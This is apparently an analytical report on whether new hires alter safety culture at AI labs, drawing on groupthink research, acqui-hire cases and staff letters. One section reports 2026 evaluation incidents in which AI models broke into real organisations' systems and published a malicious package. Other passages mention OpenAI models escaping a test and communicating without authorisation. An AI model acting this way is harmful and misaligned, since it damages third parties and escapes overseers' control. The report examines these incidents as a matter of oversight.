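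Families sued Character.AI, whose users chat with invented characters, after young users came to harm, and Google was also a defendant. The best-known case concerned a boy who died in February 2024, six months before the deal, so the loss of staff to Google can't have caused the death. In late 2025 the company stopped under-18s from having open-ended conversations with its characters. Its chief executive by then was Karandeep Anand, an outsider who had been an executive at Meta. He introduced this costly restriction, although the lawsuits gave him a strong reason to do so.

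Scale AI prepares data for training AI models. Google and OpenAI cut back their use of the company once Meta owned almost half of it, since a supplier can learn a lot about a lab's plans from the data the lab orders. In July 2025 Scale laid off about 200 employees, 14% of its staff, and ended work with 500 contractors. Jason Droege, who had taken over from Wang, said the company had expanded too quickly, so the layoffs may not have been entirely due to the deal. Many employees had at least received money for their vested shares.

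Nvidia's deal with Groq reportedly treated staff more generously. Those who moved got cash for their vested shares and Nvidia stock in place of their unvested ones, and those who stayed also received a payout. The difference matters for morale because people who feel cheated have little reason to maintain the standards of a company whose founders have left.

### Windsurf's two buyers

Windsurf, the maker of a coding tool, had expected OpenAI to buy the whole company for about $3 billion. That deal fell through on 11 July 2025, and Google immediately announced that it was hiring Mohan, his co-founder Douglas Chen and a group of researchers. Google also took a non-exclusive licence. More than 200 employees stayed at Windsurf.

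Jeff Wang, the head of business, became interim chief executive that day and later described the meeting where staff heard the news. Many had expected to hear about the sale to OpenAI. Some were angry about the money or about colleagues leaving, and a few were in tears. People who had joined in the previous year would reportedly receive nothing from Google's deal.

Over the weekend Wang negotiated a sale to Cognition, another start-up that makes coding agents, and they signed on Monday. Cognition reportedly paid about $250 million, and promised that every employee would share in the proceeds and that all their shares would vest immediately. This was far better for the staff than what they had faced on Friday.

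Three weeks later, The Information reported that Cognition had laid off 30 of them and offered buyouts to the remaining 200 or so. Anyone who accepted would get nine months' salary. Those who stayed would be expected to spend six days a week in the office and work more than 80 hours a week. Scott Wu, Cognition's chief executive, told them that the company didn't believe in work-life balance.

Cognition was using money to sort its new staff by cultural fit, much as Schneider's attraction-selection-attrition theory would predict, but within days instead of years. The offer selected for willingness to work very long hours, which isn't the same as willingness to take risks. An engineer with small children may have taken the money regardless of their views on safety, and someone devoted to careful testing may have stayed. But people who have just accepted an 80-hour week to ship products fast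 will probably find it harder to ask for a three-week delay, and a tired engineer is more likely to miss an odd test result.

Within months, the half of the team that went to Google had helped release Antigravity, a coding tool in which AI agents plan and carry out programming tasks. Google released it in November 2025, and Mohan helped introduce it. His group had evidently kept working on coding tools and kept much of its speed. It isn't public whether the group kept its old way of deciding when a product was ready or adopted Google's.

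## Can outside hires correct groupthink at a safety-focused lab?

A careful lab can be wrong about which dangers matter or whether its tests work, and its longest-serving staff may be the last to notice. In March's simulation, a moderate flow of recruits kept a firm's beliefs from becoming outdated as reality changed. The same reasoning supports hiring outsiders at a lab like Anthropic, where many staff share a theory of how AI could cause a catastrophe.

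The argument works only if similarity among staff makes them miss errors, outsiders know something the staff don't, the outsiders say it, and their colleagues act on it. If each of these conditions had an independent 70% chance of holding, all four would hold only about a quarter of the time.

### Janis's theory of groupthink

In the early 1970s the psychologist Irving Janis developed the theory of groupthink, which holds that members of a cohesive group may want agreement so much that they stop weighing alternatives realistically. His main example was the Bay of Pigs, the failed American-backed invasion of Cuba in 1961. President Kennedy's team adopted the CIA's plan without much criticism and underestimated Fidel Castro's air force. The historian Arthur Schlesinger had doubts but came to play them down.

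Janis thought that a close-knit group was the most important condition for groupthink, but not enough by itself. Other conditions include isolation from outside advice, members with similar backgrounds, and a leader who announces a preference before the discussion. Warning signs include members believing their group is morally superior and hesitating to voice doubts. One remedy Janis recommended was inviting outside experts to meetings, which Kennedy did during the Cuban Missile Crisis in 1962.

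Later tests gave the theory mixed support. Park reviewed the research in 1990 and found only 16 empirical studies, none of which showed that cohesion had a significant overall effect on groupthink. McCauley, in a 1989 analysis, instead pointed to isolation, similar backgrounds and leaders who push their own view. In 1998 Kramer re-examined Janis's cases with newer evidence and concluded that Kennedy and Lyndon Johnson had taken more outside advice than Janis thought.

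If McCauley is right, friendship among colleagues contributes little to groupthink at a lab. Having similar backgrounds and rarely hearing from outsiders contribute more, and outside hires could change both. They would do less about a chief executive who gives an opinion before anyone else does.

A group of like-minded people can also move further in the direction it already leaned, which psychologists call group polarization. In studies of mock juries, members who leaned towards a low award of damages often settled on an even lower one after discussing the case. Staff who lean towards caution might therefore make each other more cautious. A lab could be very careful about the dangers its theory describes and still overlook others.

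### Claims that Anthropic's staff think alike

In *The Cult of Anthropic*, Palazzolo describes Anthropic's staff as perhaps the most ideologically devoted of any AI developer's, and reports that some researchers call them "cultish". One reason she suggests is a regular meeting, known to staff as a "Dario Vision Quest", where Amodei talks to employees about the future of AI. She thinks the meeting has religious overtones.

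Some of Anthropic's early investors, including Jaan Tallinn and Dustin Moskovitz, had links to effective altruism, so money and recruits came partly from the same circle. Axios quotes Daniela Amodei as saying that the company has also given candidates a culture interview "since day one". This screening could narrow the range of views, but applicants are learning to prepare for it, and some pay thousands of dollars for coaching or practice interviews. A recruit who has rehearsed the expected answers may hold quite different views and have good reason to keep quiet about them.

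Coxon's criticism after he resigned points to a belief that Anthropic's staff may share. Fortune (2026) describes it as the theory that no rival will act as responsibly, so Anthropic has the best chance of building superpowerful AI safely. This belief resembles the sense of moral superiority that Janis considered a warning sign of groupthink. It could also be true, and reports about xAI's handling of Grok give it some support.

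Dario Amodei regards the shared mission as a strength. He told Fortune that Anthropic had done well at ensuring "everyone has faith that everyone else there is working for the right reason", and that staff at some other AI companies work against one another. He also says he speaks candidly at the Vision Quests. Staff learn more when the chief executive is candid, but they also hear his opinion before they have discussed the subject themselves.

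People at Anthropic may also agree without suppressing any doubts, because they chose a lab whose views they already shared or because their colleagues had good arguments. Evan Hubinger and Samuel Marks publicly supported much of what Coxon said and kept their jobs, which would be surprising at a company that punished all dissent. But their worry that AI could be catastrophic is close to the founders'. A better test would be how the company treats an employee who thinks the founders worry about the wrong catastrophe.

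There seems to be no published survey of how widely views at Anthropic vary. The company has more than 5,000 employees, far too many for everyone to belong to one social circle, but the few people who decide on a launch might all belong to one.

### What different outsiders could notice

Outside hires know different things. The table lists our guesses about what four recruits might ask about the ambiguous safety result in the earlier launch example, and how each recruit's experience could mislead them.

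| Recruit | What they might ask | How they might go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Security engineer | What could the model reach on the network during the test? | Treating the model as a tool for attackers, when it may also act without one |
| Aviation or nuclear safety engineer | Did anyone independent of the builders check the test? | Expecting a long record of past failures to show how likely this one is |
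| Biologist | Would the model's instructions work in a real laboratory? | Assuming that steps which are hard for people today will stay hard |
| Product manager | How will customers use the model in ways the test left out? | Counting on being able to withdraw it |

Not all of these recruits would ask for more time. A biologist might show that an alarming answer leaves out the difficult steps and is fairly harmless, or that a dull one contains the information an attacker lacks. A product manager might know that customers already use the model in a way that makes the result urgent.

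How much an outsider adds also depends on who already works at the lab. The first biologist at a lab of programmers probably brings more new information than the hundredth security engineer. Experience from elsewhere can also mislead people, as it did the former Navy operators at Three Mile Island.

### An experiment with fraternities and sororities

Newcomers may help even if they bring no new information. Katherine Phillips, Katie Liljenquist and Margaret Neale tested this in a 2009 experiment with members of American fraternities and sororities. Everyone read about a murder and decided who had probably done it. Three members of the same house then discussed the case. About five minutes later, a newcomer from either the same house or a different one joined them (Kellogg School of Management, 2009).

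Groups with a newcomer from another house named the right suspect 60% of the time, compared with 29% for groups whose newcomer came from their own house. But the groups with outsiders were less confident in their answers and thought their discussions had gone less well.

The outsiders hadn't contributed more new ideas. Liljenquist told BYU News that the mere presence of a socially distinct newcomer "can really shake up the group dynamic". Much of the gain came from existing members who found they agreed with the outsider and were suddenly siding with a stranger against friends. Worried about those friendships, they seem to have worked harder to understand and explain the disagreement.

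*The Pain is Worth the Gain*, another version of the research, reports that members who agreed with a newcomer from their own house felt socially validated but performed worse than those who disagreed with the newcomer.

Something similar might happen at a launch meeting. An engineer who has worked at the lab for six years privately doubts the safety test. Then a recruit from an airline says the test looks unreliable. The engineer now has to explain to old colleagues why the recruit has a point, and may work out what is wrong with the test in the process.

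The experiment also suggests that managers could misjudge an outside hire. If they ask how a meeting with the new hire went, staff may say that it was awkward and that nobody felt sure of the decision. The managers might then conclude that the hire is a poor fit, even though the awkwardness helped make the group think.

But the students had a puzzle with a correct answer and had nothing to lose by finding it. A lab often can't tell whether a launch decision was right, even months later. The newcomers also joined for only one discussion, so they were still strangers to the group. The effect might disappear once the airline recruit has spent a year with the same colleagues.

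### Whether newcomers speak and colleagues listen

A recruit who has better information still has to get others to use it. Choi and Levine (2004) studied this with three-person teams that monitored simulated aircraft. Some teams chose their own strategy, and others used one the researchers assigned. The researchers then told each team that it had succeeded or failed. A newcomer secretly working for the researchers replaced one member and proposed a different strategy.

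Teams were more likely to adopt the newcomer's proposal if they had failed, and if they hadn't chosen the original strategy themselves. A founding cohort that chose its own approach to safety and then built a hugely successful company will therefore probably be hard to persuade. The best time for an outsider to propose a change may be just after something has gone wrong.

Kane, Argote and Levine (2005) had groups of three make paper boats on a small production line. One member then moved to another group, bringing either a better or a worse way of making the boats. The researchers made some newcomers and their new groups feel like parts of one larger team, and others like members of separate teams. Groups were much more willing to adopt a better method from a newcomer they saw as part of their own team, and otherwise often ignored it.

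This looks inconsistent with the fraternity experiment, where groups did better with a newcomer from another house. The results may differ because the students already had enough information to solve the murder and needed a reason to think harder, whereas the boat makers needed to learn something from the newcomer, so it mattered whether they took that person seriously. A lab that wants a nuclear engineer's knowledge might do best to hire one whom its staff accept as sharing the mission. In such cases, Anthropic's culture interview could help get staff to listen to outsiders.

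A lab could also seek outside knowledge by sending an existing employee elsewhere for a while, but that employee may have less influence after returning. Gruenfeld, Martorana and Fan (2000) studied student groups in which some members temporarily joined another group and then returned. The groups had more distinct ideas after these members returned, but were less likely to use the returning members' ideas than before the move. If this applies to labs, colleagues may be more likely to ignore a safety researcher who has spent six months at a regulator than one who never went.

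A 2013 review by Rink, Kane, Ellemers and van der Vegt covered 50 years of research and found that groups used newcomers' knowledge relatively rarely. Evidence from real workplaces is mixed. *How Do Socially Distinctive Newcomers Fare?* reports a field experiment in which some schools received new staff whose educational background differed from the existing team's. Both these recruits and those with more similar backgrounds led teams to reflect more on their work. But existing staff rated the educationally different recruits as less competent and cooperative, even though objective evidence showed they performed just as well.

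In research summarized by the Illinois News Bureau, established employees generally reacted well to newcomers with a different professional or educational background, but worse to differences in likeability, gender or race. Schools may be an exception, because a teaching qualification also confers status. A doctorate in machine learning might do so in an AI lab too, and researchers could then underrate an experienced safety inspector without one.

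We can learn very little from these experiments about whether newcomers speak up at all. Choi and Levine's newcomer was instructed to propose a change, and the students in the murder experiment were asked for a verdict. A real recruit may stay quiet because they have unvested shares and a manager to impress. Appointing an employee to argue the opposite side wouldn't fully solve this, because people tend to be less persuasive when they argue for a view they don't hold.

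### The evaluation errors disclosed in July 2026

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a mistake at a safety-focused lab. Its Claude models broke into the systems of three real organisations during tests of the models' hacking ability. Anthropic had told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but the test environment, which came from an outside firm called Irregular, was connected to the internet. The two companies had misunderstood each other, and neither knew about the connection.

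In the most serious incident, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that had the same name as its fictional target, and got into a database with several hundred rows of live data. Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package that ran on 15 real systems. An internal research model broke into a company's application but stopped when it identified the target as real.

The precautions Anthropic lists as missing were fairly ordinary: checking every possible route to the internet before the tests, watching the logs in real time, and reviewing the records more thoroughly. A security engineer from a bank might well have asked for all of these. The simplest check would have been to try opening an outside website from the test machine.

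A newcomer would have helped most before the tests began, because reading the records afterwards would have been a much less reliable way to find the problem. Anthropic initially reviewed 141,006 test runs and found six in which a model had attacked a real organisation. Someone reading runs at random would have needed to read about 15,000 for an even chance of finding one of the six.

But outside security experts were already involved. Irregular, which describes itself as the "first frontier security lab" (Fortune, 2026), explains in *Addressing Recent Incidents* that its engineers normally check whether an invented company name belongs to anyone, but missed the real website in this case. The firm typically has only 48 to 72 hours to complete a round of tests. It has since set up an internal team to challenge its assumptions, which suggests that its staff had become too sure of some of them.

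Anthropic's own security staff also had plenty of authority. The company's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes a company-wide drive that the security team began in April. The drive took priority over other work, including research where necessary, and Anthropic moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy. But the drive missed evaluations, especially those that outside firms ran. Anthropic had relied largely on a single layer of defence, the configuration of the test environment.

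Other labs made the same mistake. Irregular's tests also involved OpenAI models, according to CyberScoop. ComplexDiscovery reports that Meta confirmed a similar case, in which an evaluator's misconfiguration gave the company's Muse Spark 1.1 model internet access. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* sums up its earlier reporting as "three breaches, three labs, one vendor". A group of like-minded friends at Anthropic doesn't explain well why three labs with different staff and attitudes to risk all trusted the same supplier.

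The problem may have been unclear responsibility more than a lack of expertise. If Anthropic assumed that Irregular had closed the connection, and Irregular assumed that Anthropic knew it was open, an extra expert at either company might have shared its assumption. Someone from aviation or nuclear power might be more used to asking who has checked the handover between two organisations. This is a guess, since nothing public shows who approved the set-up or where they had previously worked.

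Outsiders helped Anthropic find the errors without joining its staff. The company began its review on 23 July, two days after OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped from a test. In August, Anthropic was collecting records for METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models. Before METR had asked any questions, Anthropic found a set of runs that its first search had missed. Those runs revealed a fourth incident, from January 2026.

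Anthropic also changed its explanation. In July it described the incidents as closer to an operational failure than a failure of the models, partly because the models had written that they believed they were in a simulation. In a September assessment, it concluded that the models' reasoning had been biased towards that belief despite considerable evidence against it, and admitted it had relied too heavily on what they said they believed. The first explanation made Anthropic's safety training look better, so a sceptical outsider might have challenged it sooner. But Anthropic corrected it in six weeks through its own investigation, which is some evidence against groupthink.

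It is still unclear whether anyone had warned Anthropic. In a letter to Amodei, Casar (2026), a member of Congress, complained that the company hadn't fully answered his question about whether people inside or outside it had warned of such an incident. He also asked again whether anyone at Anthropic or Irregular had noticed unusual activity before 23 July. More outside expertise might have helped if nobody had noticed, but if somebody had and managers ignored them, managers could have ignored a new hire too.

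Casar's letter gives an example of the second problem at OpenAI. An internal team noticed unauthorised communication between models in late May, but the company didn't act on this information in time. OpenAI acknowledged that the significance of the communication was not escalated.

METR agreed with Anthropic to investigate the incidents and may be able to answer some of these questions. It published a separate report on 5 November about how AI speeds up Anthropic's research, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. The incident inquiry's findings did not appear to be public at that point. It is still unclear whether outside security hires would have caught the misconfiguration.

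### Outsiders with another employer

A lab can also let outsiders in without hiring them. In October 2026 Anthropic gave six METR employees office space, company hardware and access to internal systems broadly similar to that of its own risk assessors. CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* reports that METR can publish its assessments without prior approval, apart from limited redactions.

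These six people don't depend on Anthropic for a promotion, so they should find it easier than a new employee would to say something unwelcome. They also have less reason to become like their temporary colleagues. But METR grew out of a research centre founded by a former OpenAI safety researcher, and many people in its field share Anthropic's concerns about AI. The six may therefore be independent of the company but still have similar ideas about what could go wrong.

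In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs welcomes the arrangement but argues that six people "cannot audit a frontier AI lab", because they would spend most of their time keeping up with its documents. Krell's firm sells security services, so it stands to gain from demand for more checking, but the objection is reasonable. Embedded evaluators would need to choose carefully what to examine, and could miss a fault in the same way as Anthropic's own security team.

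### Diluting a sound concern

Outside hires could also talk a lab out of a correct fear. Suppose the founding cohort is right that a model which recognises its tests may behave badly after release. A recruit who has launched 50 products at a consumer app company without seeing anything like this finds the idea far-fetched. The recruit's experience makes this view sound sensible, but none of those products could recognise a test. If the lab hires enough such people and gives each an equal say, it may drop this sound concern along with its mistaken ones.

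The risk from groupthink depends partly on how the lab makes decisions. Suppose a launch has a hidden fault, and the existing staff think so alike that there is a 20% chance they all notice it and an 80% chance none of them do. An outsider with different knowledge has an independent 20% chance of noticing it. If any one person can delay the launch, adding the outsider raises the chance of catching the fault from 20% to 36%. If a delay requires a majority, the outsider makes no difference without persuading others.

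The same rule would cause more false alarms. If the existing staff and the outsider each had a 10% chance of delaying a safe launch, the chance of a delay would be 19%. A lab might accept that risk when a mistake would be hard to undo, but not for every small update to a chatbot.

Letting one person delay a launch also limits how much new hires can dilute a lab's caution. Even if sceptical recruits outnumbered the founding cohort, they couldn't outvote an engineer who wanted three more weeks of testing. Someone would have to answer the engineer's question about the ambiguous result, or the launch would be delayed.

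## If a lab's caution changes, are the newcomers the cause?

A lab that has hired thousands of people and now releases models faster may have changed because of the newcomers. It may also have changed because its leaders wanted more sales, a rival overtook it, its most cautious researchers left, or new test results gave staff less reason to worry. Several of these causes can operate at once, but they affect different people at different times, so good data could help separate them.

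| Explanation | Whose views change | When the lab's caution would change |
|---|---|---|
| Newcomers' views | Nobody's at first, because the newcomers arrive with different ones | Soon after a large intake, most of all in the teams that took the most people |
| Leaders' choices | Staff of every cohort, as they follow the leaders | After the leaders' priorities change, perhaps before any hiring |
| Commercial and competitive pressure | Staff of every cohort, and often staff at rival labs too | When a rival releases a better model or sales targets rise |
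| Departures of cautious staff | Nobody's | After those people leave, even if the lab hires nobody |
| New evidence about the models | Staff of every cohort | Soon after an incident or a surprising test result |

All five could also make a lab more cautious. For example, an alarming test result could persuade people who had previously wanted to ship.

### Hiring as a symptom

Leaders choose whom to hire, so a wave of newcomers may result from the same decision that made the lab less careful. Suppose the leaders decide in January to sell more to large companies. By June they have hired 400 salespeople and cut safety testing from three weeks to one. An outsider sees both changes at once, but the leaders would have shortened the tests even if all 400 had turned down their offers.

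Recent hiring partly fits this pattern. Epoch AI, an AI research institute, found that sales and related jobs rose over a year from 17% to 31% of Anthropic's open roles, and from 18% to 28% of OpenAI's. One advert may lead to several hires or none, so these figures show whom the leaders wanted to hire more than who joined. *How Many People Work In Anthropic Statistics By Revenue And Region (2026)* (Sci-Tech Today, 2026), a weak source that relays estimates from the data firm Revelio Labs, puts Anthropic's hires from January to July 2026 at 1,948, including 414 in sales and 89 in policy, legal and safeguards jobs.

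Mint's *Anthropic and OpenAI race to embed engineers* cites a Barron's count of about 800 engineers at the two labs who work inside customers' businesses, most of them hired within the past year. The labs presumably hired them because their leaders had already decided to pursue business customers. The new staff could still become a cause of reduced caution by making that decision harder to reverse, since people whose targets depend on a fast schedule will probably defend that schedule.

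### Splitting a fall in support

Suppose a lab has 1,000 staff, and 70% of them favour delaying a risky launch. Two years later it has 2,500 staff, of whom 750, or 30%, are early staff and the rest are newcomers. Support for delay is now 60% among the early staff and 50% among the newcomers. These figures are invented. Support across the whole lab is:

0.3 × 60% + 0.7 × 50% = 53%

Support has fallen by 17 percentage points. If the lab had hired nobody, the change among early staff would have lowered it by 10 points, from 70% to 60%. The newcomers make up 70% of the lab and are 10 points less supportive than the early staff, so the composition effect lowers support by another 7 points.

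This split depends on which change is counted first. If the early staff had stayed at 70%, the newcomers' arrival would have lowered overall support by 14 points, to 56%. The change among early staff would then have lowered it by only 3 more. The total is 17 points in either order, but this order attributes most of the fall to the newcomers instead of the early staff.

To choose between the two splits, we need to know why only half of the newcomers favour delay. If 60% of them did when they joined, and a rival's new model then made everyone at the lab less patient, 10 and 7 is the better split. If only 50% did when they joined, and the rival's model affected only the early staff, 14 and 3 is better. A lab could find out by asking people in their first week, and again a year later, whether they favour delay.

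### Departures that look like changed minds

The fall among early staff may not involve anyone changing their mind. Of the original 1,000, 700 favoured delay. If 250 of those 700 left and everyone else stayed, 450 of the remaining 750 would favour it, so a survey of early staff would show support falling from 70% to 60%.

Detecting this would require comparing each remaining person's answer with their own earlier one. If departures explain the change, the lab would do better to ask why 250 cautious people left than to try to persuade those who stayed. Some may have left because of the newcomers, so hiring could still be an indirect cause.

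At least seven signatories of "Pacing the Frontier" on the July list that akrolsmir saved had left or lost their jobs by mid-October. Jacob Coxon and David Robinson resigned, and Meta parted with Dawn Song and Bo Li of Virtue AI. OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. If someone had then collected signatures again from the labs' current staff, these seven would have been missing, although none of them is known to have become less worried.

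*The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, a Wall Street Journal article carried by the Hindustan Times, reports that the three dismissed researchers had raised concerns about new model designs that could be harder to understand or control. OpenAI said it dismissed them for breaking clear policies on handling sensitive information, not for raising concerns. The researchers dispute this. Seven people are fewer than 1% of the 1,134 signatories, so these exits alone can't have changed average views much, though they may have mattered more in small safety teams.

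### More than 1,100 signatures

Far more employees signed "Pacing the Frontier" than earlier public letters about AI risk. Few would likely have signed it if years of mass hiring had made staff indifferent to risk. The Hill reported that 13 current and former employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, six of them anonymous, signed a 2024 letter about the right to warn the public of AI risks. The October 2025 Superintelligence Statement called for a ban on developing superintelligence. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Endorsement of the Oct 2025 Superintelligence Statement* (2025) counts only 15 current employees of the same three companies among its signatories, none of them a corporate leader.

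Six people at Anthropic signed the 2025 statement, and 533 signed the July 2026 one. Anthropic's headcount roughly doubled in that time, so growth alone can't explain the increase. But the July signatories asked only for the tools to slow AI development later, a very different request from the one in 2025. Jeremy Hadfield, who works at Anthropic, wrote that he didn't consider the current pace dangerous but wanted the option to slow down. Someone at OpenAI signed while insisting that America should keep its lead.

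Leaders also made it easier to sign. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that Sam Altman said OpenAI had helped shape the wording, and that he had discussed the need to slow development with White House officials. OpenAI and Anthropic publicly supported the request. Two outside nonprofits, Guidelight AI Standards and Encode AI, helped organise the statement, according to The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*. The signatures should therefore not be read as a staff revolt against managers.

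The subject of a letter also seems to make a large difference to how many people sign it. Axios' *Google, OpenAI workers push for military AI limits* (2026) gives an early count of more than 160 signatures from Google and more than 40 from OpenAI on a February letter about military uses. In July, Google had only slightly more signatories, at 191, while OpenAI had 330.

New evidence about the models probably contributed. *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* (Gold, 2026) notes that OpenAI had disclosed its models' attack on another company a week earlier. A data engineer at Meta cited that attack as a clear warning. Matthew Rahtz, who had worked on tests of AI capabilities for three years, called the recent pace of progress a shock. Comments like his suggest within-cohort change, because the pace surprised him despite his experience.

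But only 70 of the signatories left a comment, and people may misjudge why they hold a view. The organisers had also probably started work before the attack became public. The statement is about AI that automates AI research, and Anthropic had published its own research on that subject the month before.

### Who signed

The list doesn't show whether newcomers were more or less likely to sign than early staff. It gives each person's employer and sometimes a job title, but not when they joined or where they worked before. Other sources give those details for a few people. Dario Amodei and four other Anthropic co-founders signed, as did Coxon, who had been at Anthropic for only a few months, and Arthur Conmy, who had left Google in June. At least eight people from Anthropic and OpenAI gave job titles in sales, so support wasn't confined to founders or safety researchers.

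Anthropic's signatories must also include people who joined during its rapid growth. Revelio estimates that the company had 530 staff in the second quarter of 2023, which is fewer than the 533 signatures, and many of those staff will have left or not signed.

That still doesn't show which group was more likely to sign. Suppose Anthropic had 400 staff who joined before mid-2023 and 4,900 who joined later, and 133 of the early staff and 400 of the newcomers signed. A third of the early staff would have signed, compared with about 8% of the newcomers, even though newcomers would make up three quarters of the signatories.

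A researcher could make progress by matching the 867 named signatories with their LinkedIn profiles, which usually show joining dates and earlier jobs. The researcher would also need joining dates for the people who didn't sign. The other 267 signatories were anonymous, so if newcomers were more afraid to give their names, perhaps because their shares had not yet vested, the matched data would understate their support.

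*Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, on Mowshowitz's blog thezvi, relays Andrew Trask's estimate that 9.8% of Anthropic's staff, 3.3% of OpenAI's and 1.9% of Google DeepMind's had signed the letter by the evening of 28 July. Trask used LinkedIn headcounts, which put OpenAI at more than 10,000 people, over twice The Information's figure. On either headcount, more than nine in ten of OpenAI's employees hadn't signed.

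Some of those people may have disagreed, while others may have been busy, nervous or unaware of the letter. At Anthropic, anywhere from about 10% of staff to nearly all of them could have agreed with the request. Willison, a programmer who writes about AI, later gave a total of 1,324 signatories, but a few hundred extra names do little to narrow that range.

### Researchers and OpenAI's position on regulation

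Some employees seem to have influenced company policy directly. Researchers and other staff told Curi that they had helped push OpenAI from resisting regulation towards working with lawmakers in several states. The company backed a transparency bill in Illinois and, at the last moment, a California bill on independent audits. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, also dropped plans to give another $25 million to a pro-AI political group that some researchers had openly criticised.

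An OpenAI spokesperson said the company's positions ultimately came from what it was seeing in its own technology. Other people close to the companies told Curi that executives were responding to political backlash, and had stopped resisting rules and started trying to make them as favourable as possible. Both explanations could be true, because an executive who already expects regulation has less reason to refuse when a leading scientist asks for it.

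If a lab depends on 30 hard-to-replace scientists who want stricter rules, those scientists may be just as powerful after the lab hires 3,000 people who don't care about regulation. Average staff support for stricter rules, which the worked example measures, could then fall a long way without changing company policy. Nothing published shows when most of these researchers joined or where they came from.

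Support for regulation is also only indirect evidence of caution, because a company may welcome rules that bind its rivals without slowing its own releases.

### The training pauses

The training pauses that followed the incidents of summer 2026 are better evidence because they delayed the labs' own work. OpenAI stopped one type of training on its latest models for two weeks and held back its largest planned run until 28 August, according to its own post, *Path to Astra*. Anthropic's August post on security describes a pause of several weeks in its riskier training environments.

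Both companies paused despite fast hiring and fast commercial growth. *An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026) calculates that their combined annual revenue rate rose from $30 billion at the start of the year to $105 billion in August. If more revenue always made labs less cautious, these two should have been especially unwilling to pause. The pauses came soon after the incidents, so new evidence explains their timing better than a change in staff does, though leaders still had to decide how to respond to that evidence.

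Still, pausing after a model has broken into another company's systems is weak evidence of caution, because even a careless lab might do so for fear of lawsuits or regulators. OpenAI had also failed to act on its staff's discovery in late May, so a more cautious company might have paused about two months earlier. We can't tell whether either lab would have paused sooner, or for longer, with fewer newcomers.

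Competition seems to have limited how cautious the companies would be. According to thezvi, Anthropic claims in its prospectus that it will lose to rivals unless it achieves AI that improves itself. CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* reports that the company also acknowledged new models could develop too quickly for it to evaluate and safeguard.

The founders control Anthropic's votes, so they could accept slower growth. But they would risk losing customers and staff to a faster rival, which may be why they want any slowdown to cover the whole industry.

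### Data that could settle the question

The most useful evidence would be an anonymous survey, repeated every six months, that records when each person joined and where they worked before. Each time, respondents would say whether they favour going ahead with the same fictional launch, such as one with an ambiguous test result three days before release. If more people favour launching over time, their norms have probably shifted. If their answers stay the same but the lab delays fewer real launches, the cause is more likely to be better test results or a decision by its leaders.

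An outside organisation could give each employee a private code to compare that person's answers over time and identify the earlier views of people who had since left. If support is really 60% in one group and 50% in another, a survey needs about 385 answers from each to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Anthropic and OpenAI have enough employees for this, but their earliest cohorts are too small. Separate results for those cohorts would be unreliable and might reveal who had said what.

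Staff would have to trust that a survey was anonymous. Before OpenAI dismissed the three safety researchers, its security team asked them to unlock their personal phones, according to Hindustan Times. OpenAI said that it never dismisses people for raising concerns, in a statement quoted in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*. But the researchers told the board that their dismissal frightened the staff who remained, as Mediafax's *Cercetători concediați de OpenAI denunță riscurile legate de inteligența artificială* reports. Employees who believe the researchers may give safe answers to any survey that managers run.

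Labs could also record objections, including who asked for more time, how long they had worked there and what happened next. A fall in objections is hard to interpret by itself, because staff may have become careless or afraid, or the models may have had fewer problems. Comparing the records with the survey would help. If most newcomers privately favour delay but almost none ever ask for it, the lab should look at how managers treat people who object.

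Comparing launch decisions before and after a large intake would show whether any of this affects what the lab does. Suppose one product team takes in 40 people from a consumer app company, and its average extra testing after an ambiguous result falls from 20 days to 11. Over the same period, a similar team that takes in nobody goes from 20 days to 16. Company-wide changes probably explain four days of the first team's nine-day drop, and the newcomers may have caused the other five. The study of financial advisers made a similar comparison between branches of a merged firm.

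Leaders may send the most newcomers to the teams with the tightest deadlines, which would make the newcomers look responsible for the hurry. A lab could avoid this by randomly assigning some recruits among teams that all want them. It would also need to compare many launches, since two teams could easily differ by five days by chance.

METR may be well placed to collect such data, because its staff already work inside Anthropic. It also took part in a pilot at OpenAI with Redwood Research, another safety nonprofit, although METR said OpenAI had redacted some of the findings it could share. Both arrangements are for assessing safety, not staff attitudes, so the labs would have to agree to add staff surveys and records of joining dates and past launch decisions. They could start with the surveys, which would reveal no model designs.
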